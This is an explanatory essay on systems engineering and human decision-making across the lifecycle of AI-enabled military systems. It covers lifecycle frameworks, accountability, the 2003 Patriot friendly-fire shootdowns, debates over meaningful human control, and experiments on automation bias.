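# Systems engineering for AI-enabled military systems and the human decisions in their lifecycle

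## Systems engineering and what changes when software learns from data

Systems engineering is the discipline of designing, integrating and managing a whole system, including the people in it, from first idea to retirement. Armed forces rely on it for projects too complex for any one specialist to understand fully, such as a warship or an air defence network. Many military systems now contain artificial intelligence (AI). In an AI-enabled system, software that learned its behaviour from data performs at least one function, such as picking out vehicles in drone video or predicting when an engine will need repair. The people who plan, build, test, buy, field, update and retire these systems disagree about which of their decisions matter most.

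### Why the whole differs from its parts

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's professional body, defines a system in *System and SE Definitions* as an arrangement of parts that together show behaviour or meaning that the individual parts do not. Engineers call such features emergent properties. An aircraft's range is one example, since no wing, engine or fuel tank has a range by itself. Emergent properties depend on the parts, the relations among them and their surroundings, so a crew can extend an aircraft's range by flying at a different height, without changing any part. Safety is also emergent. An aircraft may crash even if every component meets its own specification, because two components interact badly or a display misleads the pilot.

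"Emergence" is also used more loosely to mean a surprise nobody could have foreseen, so INCOSE's *Definition of System* leaves the word out of the formal definition to avoid confusion. An aircraft's range is emergent, but it should not surprise the design team.

In *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Assaad and Hepworth (2025) count an aircraft's designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots as parts of the system because the machine cannot function without them. NASA's *SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering* also includes personnel, processes and procedures alongside hardware and software. An engineer who includes people in the system will treat maintainers' training as something to design and test, rather than treating a badly trained maintainer as an outside cause of failure.

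### From need to retirement

Suppose an army needs earlier warning of vehicles approaching a base. Engineers and users turn this need into a concept of operations, which describes how people would work with the system, including when parts of it have broken. From this they derive requirements, which are written, checkable statements of what the system must do and under which conditions, such as "the system shall detect a moving vehicle at three kilometres, in daylight and in rain". The architecture then divides the work among a camera, software, a radio link and a human operator, and defines how these connect. At NASA, engineers repeat the division level by level until each piece is small enough to build, buy or reuse.

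Once the parts are built, engineers integrate them into larger assemblies and check each assembly, because a part that works alone can fail when combined with others. Verification shows that the system complies with each "shall" in the requirements. Validation shows that it serves its purpose, in the intended environment, for the people who will use it. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if the requirements are wrong. For example, the warning system might detect every vehicle at three kilometres, as required, but sound an alarm for each passing tractor, so the operators switch it off.

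After validation the army fields the system and then sustains it, which means monitoring, repairing and updating it, possibly for decades. Finally the system is retired, and someone has to store, archive or dispose of the equipment and its data. A system can be in several stages at once, however, as Yokell, Endler and Roedler point out in *Life Cycle Stages*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers. NASA treats any upgrade as a new development and sends it back through the whole process.

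Systems engineers put great weight on the early steps, partly because of cost. NASA reproduces a curve from the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, in which a programme has spent only about 15% of its lifetime cost by the end of design but has already committed about 75% of it. The exact numbers vary between projects, as NASA notes, and matter less than the general shape. The curve covers only cost, so it doesn't show whether early decisions fix a system's behaviour as firmly, which is more doubtful once software learns from data.

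### Decision gates and the people who sit at them

Decision gates separate the stages. SEBoK's *Decision Gate (glossary)* defines a gate as an approval event with entry and exit criteria, after which work continues only if the decision-makers agree. They review progress so far and readiness for what comes next. Yokell and colleagues list five possible outcomes: begin another stage, continue the present one, return to an earlier one, pause, or terminate. They also allow that a programme may meet some criteria only after the decision, or never. A passed gate is therefore evidence that someone with authority approved the work, but it does not prove that the system met every criterion.

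Engineers rarely make that decision themselves. In the American system, the Defense Acquisition University's *Technical Reviews and Audits* has the programme manager, the systems engineer and the lead software engineer agree on what counts as success in each technical review. The reviews inform the milestone decisions, which are made by an official called the milestone decision authority. The best-known American gates, Milestones A, B and C, allow a programme to proceed to technology maturation, full engineering development and production respectively. For one class of major programmes, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), in its 2022 text, gives the decision to an under secretary of defense. For others, the acquisition chief of each service may delegate it to the lowest appropriate level. The same instruction lets the decision authority specify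 the decision points and adjust the timing and scope of reviews.

The Pentagon is changing who holds these roles. In November 2025 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a reorganisation. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reported that under it authority runs directly from the programme manager to a "portfolio acquisition executive" responsible for a group of related programmes. The Air Force gave its existing programme executives that title on 4 July 2026. It also delegated milestone decisions to them, except on certain major and special-interest programmes, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows that the Pentagon amended the framework instruction in April 2026.

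British practice uses the same idea but emphasises the investment decision. Government Project Delivery's *Glossary* defines a gate as a point for confirming that the decision to invest remains valid. A reviewer working to that definition looks at the business case, and considers the condition of the technology because the business case depends on it.

### What a learned component changes

These methods were developed for machines whose behaviour somebody had written down. That includes rule-based AI, which Johnson (2021), in the US Naval Postgraduate School paper *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes as expert knowledge that people have coded into long series of if-then rules. To testers, such programs are ordinary software, so the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) does not cover them.

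In machine learning, by contrast, developers choose a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. They then run a process that feeds it examples and adjusts the parameters whenever the output is wrong. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a large language model billions, and engineers generally cannot look up what any one of them means. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, divide the work into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. People make decisions in all four stages. For the base-warning system, someone chooses which videos to collect, someone else labels the vehicles in them, and a third person decides what error rate is acceptable.

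Such a component is hard to specify in full for the same reason that it is useful. According to *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, a key strength of AI is that it can handle settings where the possible inputs are too many and too complex for conventional software. If engineers could write down what separates a tank from a tractor at every angle, in every light and under every kind of camouflage, they could program the rule directly. Since they cannot, they specify the result, such as the share of vehicles to be detected in certain conditions, and the component learns the method from data. The training examples then serve as much of the specification, and a gap in them acts like a missing requirement that nobody reviewed or signed off.

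Verification also becomes harder. The Pentagon guidebook names several causes, including models' opacity and their sensitivity to small changes in input, and concludes that exhaustive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers find it hard to generalise from the cases they tried to untested ones.

The best-known way for a learned component to fail is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, gives the example of a model that learns to schedule aircraft maintenance from past records. In a war of attrition, commanders may want only minimal upkeep for aircraft they expect to lose soon, and the records don't prepare the model for that. The records are also incomplete, because data is often lost when an aircraft fails catastrophically.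 Civil systems meet shifting conditions too, but in war an enemy has reason to cause the shift deliberately. British policy addresses one common case, the purchase of a civil robot or vehicle that contains AI. The MOD requires the armed forces to identify the "military delta", the gap between the conditions its makers designed for and those of military use, and to test how far performance drops across it.

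More data would help, but military data are hard to get. Johnson distinguished data that are ready for use, data that exist but nobody saves, and data that do not exist until a navy simulates them or gathers them in exercises and war games, at considerable cost. Secrecy restricts sharing, and an adversary may try to corrupt the data developers collect. Techniques for training on little or simulated data have advanced since her paper appeared in 2021, but secrecy and the rarity of some events are not technical obstacles, and better models do not remove them.

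### Three kinds of AI-enabled system

How much a failure matters depends on what the system does and where a person stands in relation to its output.

A decision-support system sorts information or proposes actions for a person who makes the decision. Israel's Gospel, as Wood and colleagues describe it, processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets, and Israel says a human operator must approve any strike. An error in such a system takes effect only through a person's decision, which is a safeguard if that person has the time and knowledge to disagree, but a much weaker one if they have come to trust the system's proposals.

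An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Autonomy does not require learning. Missiles that home on enemy radar have operated autonomously without it for decades. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile adds a learned component. Its maker says that in an emergency it can lock on to fixed targets without the operator, using deep learning on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would amount to less than ten hours of film and doubt that it is enough. The comparison is loose because selected still pictures can differ from one another far more than successive frames of a film do. Whether the pictures are enough depends on the range of terrain, weather and disguise they cover, which cannot be determined from the published number.

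Staff also use general-purpose language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can draft, summarise or write code on request. Ask Sage, a platform for US defence and other government employees, offers such models through a chat window for tasks from coding to procurement paperwork. Their errors do not directly cause physical damage, but the MOD warns that credible wrong answers may mislead people into poor decisions. These tools also fit the engineering sequence badly, because validation means checking whether a product serves its intended purpose, and a tool that will answer almost any question has no single purpose.

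Real systems often combine these kinds. Assaad and Hepworth sketch a command network in which software proposes courses of action to a commander who also directs uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles. If the commander does not decide on a proposed action, the network takes no further step.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A fielded AI system does not have to keep learning, though many discussions of military AI assume that it does. Developers can freeze a model at release, so that its parameters stay fixed until people retrain it and issue a new version. The base-warning camera would then run the same model in December as in June. Freezing makes a model repeatable but not necessarily predictable. Engineers can expect the same output when they rerun the same image, but may still be unable to predict the output for a new one. Freezing also does not protect against distribution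 shift, because the world keeps changing after release.

A model that keeps learning adjusts its parameters in use. British policy allows for the possibility that an autonomous system may change its own actions in this way without human intervention, and *Principles into Practice*, a British tool for defence research, includes online learning among the things that managers of a deployment may have to provide for. The camera could adapt to its first snowfall without an update, but the model in service soon differs from the one that testers examined. The official at the gate, who would approve a particular product if the model were frozen, instead approves a process of change whose results nobody has yet seen. For this reason, Johnson suggested that validation may have to continue during operations.

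### Four views of where human decisions matter most

Assaad and Hepworth hold that human decisions govern a system across its whole lifecycle, and that identifiable people must answer for those decisions at every stage. Others hold that control belongs with the commander or operator who decides, at the moment of use, whether to act. A third group wants armed forces to field systems early and improve them in service, an approach associated with the November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name). A fourth view is that AI matures largely by itself, so the decisions people make during a system's lifecycle matter less as the technology improves.

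## The view that human decisions govern the whole lifecycle

Conn and Bode (2025) argue in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* that debates about military AI often start too late, by asking who is to blame after an imagined accident in which a system mistakes a civilian for a target and fires. People have the least direct control over an autonomous system when it is in use, because that is when it is most autonomous. They have more control during research, design, testing and procurement, when they can still change how the system behaves or refuse to field it.

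Even the choices left to a commander depend on that earlier work. Suppose a commander wants to send an uncrewed aircraft into an area where the enemy jams communications and nobody can recall it. The decision to launch depends on how the commander expects the aircraft to behave. That expectation comes from developers' documents, demonstrations and test results. If those are wrong, a careful commander can still make a bad decision. Conn and Bode think this matters less with conventional weapons. Users can generally foresee what such a weapon will do, and investigators can usually tell an operator's mistake from a design flaw or physical damage.

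Proponents of this view also want people to reword the usual question, "What happens if the system misidentifies a target?", because it implies that the machine makes the decision. They would instead ask what happens if a person permits a deployment that results in force against civilians, and who was responsible at each earlier stage. They concede that the new wording doesn't settle the hardest legal problems, but it does give an investigator more people to question.

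Conn and Bode would hold those earlier decision-makers accountable if their choices contributed to harm, but this is difficult under existing law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Criminal Law* states the basic principle that people are responsible only for their own acts or those of their agents. An engineer who picked the training images three years before a strike did not order the strike, and the officer who ordered it was not the engineer's agent. Conn and Bode accept that the laws of war focus on the time of use, and that states may need new rules to cover people who made decisions earlier.

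But accountability can be wider than criminal guilt. Conn and Bode use the word to mean that officials and institutions have a duty to answer for what they did, with some recourse if they fail in their obligations. A defence ministry can make a test director explain why a system passed, and can remove the director, even if no one has committed a war crime. This kind of accountability already works for designers and buyers as well as commanders, but only if the ministry is willing to investigate its own staff.

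### Nine stages and five recurring activities

Conn and Bode recommend a framework they helped to write, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024). It comes from a research group at the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering body. The group wanted to identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements and determine who is responsible and accountable across a system's life.

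The framework has nine stages, some of which can overlap. Five activities recur throughout: evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns; handing over responsibility, accountability and knowledge; training people and integrating them with the system; testing, monitoring, updating and maintaining it; and assessing risk. Testing and training are also stages in their own right. A programme that tests its software only before fielding, however thoroughly, does not follow the framework.

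The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) gives detailed practices for the nine stages. A team led from the University of Southern Denmark compiled this toolkit from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists. The table below draws mainly on the toolkit, which covers operational command and tactical use together because their practices overlap. The toolkit specifies no record for procurement, training or political decisions, so for those stages the table gives the record that a later reviewer would need.

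| Stage | Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know | What record should remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Whether to build the system, for which uses, and at what risk | Political and strategic decision-makers | Likely places and conditions of use; the system's part in the use of force; which human skills it might erode | Permitted uses and their limits; risk thresholds |
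| 2. Research and development | Which data to train on, what the display shows, how a person can intervene | Designers, researchers and developers | The limits set at stage 1; how much information users can absorb | Where the data came from, who selected and labelled them, and their known gaps |
| 3. Procurement | Whether a product fits the original purpose | Procurement officials | Where the product may depart from that purpose; users' views on when they must be able to intervene | Reasons for the purchase and known shortfalls |
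| 4. Testing | Whether the system is ready, needs changes or should not enter service | Testers, including legal and ethical advisers, with operators' input | Performance in expected and unexpected conditions; whether users understand the output | Test methods, limitations, malfunctions and the response to them |
| 5. Training and human-system integration | What to teach, to whom, and when to repeat it | Officials who design military training | The system's blind spots; what the latest update changed; how people come to trust it too much | Who has trained on which version, and the procedure for failures |
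| 6. Political and strategic decisions | Whether to use the system in a particular conflict | Political leaders and military officials | Its limits; the risk of escalation; how an adversary may respond | Reasons for allowing use and the risks considered |
| 7–8. Operational command and tactical use | Where and when to use it, and whether to act on an output | Commanders and operators | Whether conditions match those planned for; what other intelligence indicates | A log of the targeting process; data on malfunctions and accidents |
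| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Whether to continue, pause, update or withdraw it | Commanders, with a panel of legal, technical and other experts | How results in use compare with the risk assessment | The comparison, the history of the data, and the findings sent to developers |

The toolkit's evidence is expert judgement. It notes that defence organisations already apply many of these practices to other military systems, but it does not compare programmes that followed them with programmes that did not. The publications also share contributors. Bode led the toolkit project and co-wrote the argument with Conn, while Assaad and Hepworth were among the 49 specialists. Agreement among these publications is therefore weaker support than agreement among independent ones would be.

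Programmes can easily skip the question in the first row of whether to use a system at all. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, argue that planners should ask it before they ask how to use the system responsibly. They also point out that engineers generally use "lifecycle" to mean a sequence of stages, while lawyers and political scientists often use it to mean the continuing interaction of technology with the people and institutions around it. A programme can complete every engineering stage without anyone checking, for instance, that the legal adviser understood the test report. Dorsey and colleagues warn that a list of stages without real oversight can become a checklist that only makes governance look responsible. The table above could become such a checklist if someone filled in every cell but never showed the documents to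 a person with the power to stop the programme.

The decisions in the early rows also require foresight that people may not have. Conn and Bode note that some of the first contributors may be researchers at commercial companies who do not expect their programs to end up in weapons. The AutoPractices Project acknowledges that armed forces buying finished products may struggle to involve users in the first two stages. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* states that the same concept may succeed or fail depending on choices at any point in the lifecycle, so the ministry cannot list acceptable concepts in advance.

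The toolkit proposes restricting use so that planners have less to predict. Planners specify the regions, periods and types of target for which they intend the system, and commanders then stay within those limits "to the extent possible". That qualification matters because a unit under attack may have to choose between using a system outside its limits and going without it. The designers cannot make that choice for the unit, but they can tell it in advance what they did not test.

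### A command network through four stages

Assaad and Hepworth reduce the nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. They keep three recurring activities: checking legal, regulatory and policy requirements, preparing the people involved, and assessing risk. They leave out ethics because they consider it too broad and subjective for a model of technical accountability. Their example is the commander's network of aircraft and ground vehicles from the previous section.

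During planning, the team decides what the network may and may not do and what role the commander will have, and identifies the laws and policies that apply. Where none exist yet, Assaad and Hepworth suggest using technical standards, which are not legally binding. The team also works out who will need training, including the commander, maintainers, safety staff, designers and developers. A first risk assessment covers technical dangers and the time needed to comply with the law.

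During design, the team divides the network into its platforms, because an aircraft and a ground vehicle come under different rules. Those rules may conflict, or a requirement for one vehicle may create work on another. The team therefore has to settle how the platforms connect to one another and to their operators. It also adds the more specific technical risks to its assessment.

During development, engineers build and test each platform, then test the whole network. They also test the commander and operators in simulations and live trials to find out whether their training works. The team then uses the trial results to revise its earlier estimates of how likely and how severe each risk is.

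Deployment combines operation and maintenance, which different teams may handle. Maintainers can schedule work on a vehicle's engine more easily than work on its software. The software may need new data, a changed interface or recertification of the model as conditions drift from the training data. Each operating environment needs its own risk assessment. On a mission, people and machines cross-check a possible threat. The commander then verifies the threat, with a human-led legal review, and chooses a response. Afterwards the software sends an autonomous reconnaissance team to check the result.

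Assaad and Hepworth say the example demonstrates their model's effectiveness. It does show that the model can organise the work, and that most of the commander's options come from decisions other people made years earlier. But the network is imaginary, and nobody in the example misses a deadline or runs out of money, so it cannot show that following the model makes a real network safer.

The shorter model also omits a useful part of the IEEE framework, in which handing over responsibility and knowledge is a separate, recurring activity. Assaad and Hepworth require a responsible person and a record for each task, but they give less attention to how the person at one stage makes sure the next person understands the findings.

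### Control that designers give or withhold

A person who is present when a system is used may still be unable to control it. Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, her notes for United Nations talks in Geneva, describes "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform legal and safety functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, identify twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across the lifecycle. They conclude that armed forces cannot ensure that people are able to act by looking only at the last steps of targeting.

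British researchers have tried to turn this into something engineers can build. Boardman and McNeish work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on NATO research that describes human control along six dimensions:

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
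- ability to change the system's behaviour, in real time or by setting limits in advance
- time to decide and intervene
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system's state and the reasons for its recommendations
- ability to predict what the system will do in different circumstances

Each is a matter of degree. An operator may understand the situation perfectly and have no time to act on it.

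The NATO group drafted sample requirements for each dimension. One is that the system shall give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project has to work out and then test with users. If engineers settle on a design that leaves four seconds, even a conscientious operator cannot take longer. If a project never sets the value, testers cannot check whether the system meets the requirement.

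Boardman and McNeish allow for cases where no one can supervise a system as it runs. An enemy may cut communications, a missile defence system may need to react too fast for human supervision, or one person may have too many machines to watch. People may then have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and how the system can act. This makes planning and design more important, but Boardman and McNeish identify two unsolved difficulties. People may control each system separately and still lose control when several systems interact. And when conditions change during an operation, someone must quickly judge whether the original controls are still adequate.

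### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army air defence system, is a real case for testing these claims. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons. It also exchanges coded signals with aircraft to check whether they are friendly. Conn and Bode treat air defence systems as forerunners of military AI because, in automatic mode, they can detect and fire on targets within limits that people programmed. The case can therefore test the argument about human decisions, but not claims specific to software that learns from data.

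During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements and called the rate unacceptable. The figure fits two engagements of friendly aircraft out of eleven, with the other nine against Iraqi missiles.

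The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is secret, but it released a summary in 2005. The panel criticized the weapon but considered it a "substantial success" against missiles.

Some causes lay in design. SpaceNews reported the panel's findings that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that crews could not combine data from the Patriot's radar and other battlefield sensors. Development priorities may help explain this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted one critic who said that identifying friend or foe "clearly was not a priority", and reported that the Pentagon had invested $3 billion since 1991 in improving the Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles.

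The identification problem was also known before the war. In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". This is strong evidence that decisions made before use contributed to the deaths. It also counts against the view that better information would solve the problem, because officials had the information and did not act on it effectively.

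Operating procedure was another cause. The panel found that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. A battery's autonomy depends on its software and the procedures the army sets, so the problem can be traced to decisions made before the engagements. The remedy, however, was more human involvement at the moment of use. The finding can therefore support both those who emphasise the whole lifecycle and those who emphasise the operator.

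The evidence on training comes from a British government report on the loss of the Tornado. According to The Register (2004), the report described inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. It also linked the loss to a failure of the Tornado's own identification system, which an inquiry confined to the Patriot programme could have missed. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own, so the crew had reason to think they were under attack.

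Together, the findings support the claim that the crew's decision was only the last of many. They do not establish how much each cause contributed, or whether correcting one of them would have saved the aircraft. Either an experienced crew or a working identification system might have been enough on its own.

### When responsibility is spread across many people

The Patriot case also shows why critics worry about shared responsibility. Designers, budget officials, trainers, aircraft maintainers and the crew could each truthfully say that the accident also required someone else's failure. When so many people are partly responsible, an institution may hold none of them responsible. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), argues that existing individual, forensic and political accountability are insufficient for these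 weapons. It proposes "imputed accountability", a way to identify who ought to answer for actions that those forms do not cover.

Assaad and Hepworth propose appointing one or more responsible people for every recurring activity at each stage. Naming an owner stops people from assuming that a known problem belongs to another office, but this works only if the owner can act on the problem. An official who signs the risk assessment but cannot delay fielding or obtain money for a repair may become what Boardman and McNeish, borrowing a term from earlier research, call a "moral crumple zone", a person whose role is to absorb blame for events beyond their control. The officials at the decision gates described earlier can stop the programme, so the owner of each risk needs a way to reach them.

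Dorsey and colleagues particularly emphasize records, which let investigators trace a failure back through use, testing and design to the original plan. But people can also use a written warning to hand over responsibility without making sure the recipient understands it. The AutoPractices Project therefore wants developers to ensure that people read and understand the documentation on training data. Records also help only people who are allowed to see them, and the public still has only a summary of the panel's Patriot report.

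Transferring knowledge involves feedback and training as well as sending documents forward. Bode recommends that operators be able to challenge a system's outputs and report problems to people at earlier stages, which depends on an organisation being open to criticism. Conn and Bode want repeated training, and testers who warn if a system is turning its users into button-pushers. They also recommend using the Pentagon's newly adopted scale of human readiness to check that a programme has prepared its users.

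Conn and Bode's most practical suggestion is to ask, after an accident, whether the user had enough training on the interface, whether the data arrived in a form and at a speed the user could follow, and whether the user understood the system's limits. If not, they say, it may be unreasonable to blame the operator or even the commander, and responsibility may belong with people at earlier stages. Investigators would have to test the answers. Otherwise, a training certificate could be taken as evidence that the operator understood a system nobody could have used properly in the time available, and the designers could escape blame.

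This view depends on a programme having stages, owners and records. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that organisations are developing and deploying AI decision-support systems entirely outside systems engineering practice. When one of those systems contributes to a wrongful strike, investigators may find no test director to question and no record of who accepted the risk. The person who approved the target may be the only decision-maker they can identify.

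## The view that control belongs at the moment of use

Many lawyers and arms-control campaigners would look first to the person who approved the target for human control, however many others shaped the system. An engineer cannot know years ahead that a family will move into a certain building or that an enemy commander will sleep there one night, but the officer who decides on the strike can at least try to find out.

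The law of war also places its main duties at the moment of use, and none of them passes to the software or its maker. As Perry World House summarises the rules, commanders must take constant care to spare civilians, verify their targets, and take precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm. If they still expect some harm, they must weigh it against the military advantage they expect from the attack, a test called proportionality.

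Proportionality is the hardest of them to settle in advance, because both sides of the comparison change from one attack to the next. Destroying a bridge may matter a lot on the morning an armoured column is due to cross it, but hardly at all the day after. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, traces attempts to quantify such judgements from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. It warns that heavy reliance on computer models may displace the contextual reasoning that lawful decisions need, and may make harm to civilians seem normal.

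Someone has to exercise judgement when an attack is imminent. The evidence is mixed on whether that person can also serve as a dependable check on a machine.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners turned this view into a demand for "meaningful human control". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that called on the British government in 2013 to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted people to control individual attacks. Human Rights Watch later asked for the same and said control over an operation as a whole would not be enough.

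Wood complains that Moyes and his organisation gave only a passing account of what such control requires. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person to have a proper moral understanding of what the system does, so that others can trace its behaviour back to someone. A weapon that continues towards a tank after the crew has climbed out to surrender would fail the tracking condition, even if the officer who launched it understood it perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons were likely to fail this condition.

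Governments have preferred looser wording. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase specifies when people must exercise that judgement, so a government can accept both and still field a weapon that nobody supervises after launch.

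### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, asked Congress to pass a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group wants whoever removes the person from the decision to have to justify doing so.

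It also wants vendors to pass a certification before they win a contract. They would have to supply a document listing gaps in the training data, known failures, and the uses the system is not certified for. Even these advocates of control at the moment of use think it depends on work others do much earlier.

The evidence for choosing five seconds is thin. The group says that people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe. A driver needs to see where the other cars are, but an officer considering a strike may need to find out whether a school is still open, which cannot be done in five seconds. The group itself says that the minimum is necessary for oversight but does not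 guarantee it.

Its main historical example also fits the rule badly. In the 2003 Tornado shootdown, the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The group argues that nobody can assess and override a recommendation in that time, and five seconds is even shorter. Congress might well exempt the Patriot anyway, because it is a time-critical defensive system.

The minimum would also do little about decision-support systems. Someone who approves a proposed strike after twenty seconds has already taken four times the minimum. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons because bias, system error and speed can also distort human oversight of decision support. The proposal would still make it harder for armed forces to drift into fully autonomous attack without telling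 anyone, though this is a narrower benefit than meaningful control.

### Control before launch

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks the emphasis on the last decision is mistaken. His 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute starts with soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. They must judge whether this van is the threat from its movements, the time of day and how near it is to known threats. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which Santoro considers a poor basis for killing someone.

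He points out that any way of deciding will sometimes miss a real attacker and sometimes kill an innocent driver, and that reducing one error tends to increase the other. How much of each to accept is a matter for doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability, so leaders should settle it beforehand and designers should build it into the system. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, rather than second-guess each one. He believes a badly constructed system "cannot be rescued reliably by real-time human oversight".

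Santoro is persuasive about the trade-off, since few people would want each lieutenant to choose a personal tolerance for civilian deaths. His argument about cues is weaker because it assumes an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". A soldier who bought bread from that van yesterday knows something that no sensor recorded. Santoro also does not discuss the fact that drift takes several engagements to show up as a pattern, and people may have died by then.

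Wood, in a different reply, agrees that people must control autonomous weapons but denies that they must supervise them after launch. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also restrict its range, its running time and the kinds of target it may engage. He argues that a weapon used this way extends its users' will, much as a thermostat carries out the wishes of whoever set it.

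Wood calls the demand for direct control over every attack a ban in disguise. Taken literally, it would forbid anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. Human Rights Watch openly wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so it would not object to that word, but the point about existing defences is serious.

His argument has limits, some of which he states. He assumes users act in good faith and excludes systems that keep learning in the field. He accepts that precautions must grow as more time and distance separate the launch from the strike. Civilians may appear where the user did not expect them, such as a farmer working through the night to save a harvest or a family fleeing on a tractor. Users therefore have the most control on a short mission over empty ground and the least when a weapon searches for hours near a town.

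Santoro and Wood also differ on where control lies. Santoro puts most of it with the designers, perhaps years before a strike, while Wood leaves much of it to the officer who picks the area and time and can still weigh the likely harm to civilians against the value of the target. That officer resembles the one the campaigners have in mind.

A person at the controls can make matters worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The example applies only partly to targeting, because the navy repeats the same launch many times and learns at once whether it worked, whereas an army may never find out who was in a vehicle it struck.

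### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Researchers use "automation bias" to mean relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and "algorithm aversion" to mean rejecting its advice when that advice deserves trust. Both would make a person less useful as a check on the machine.

Earlier experiments had mostly used small American samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20%. It peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more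 background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity seems to have made people more suggestible, though switching is a crude measure because some people were right to switch.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and attitudes to AI.

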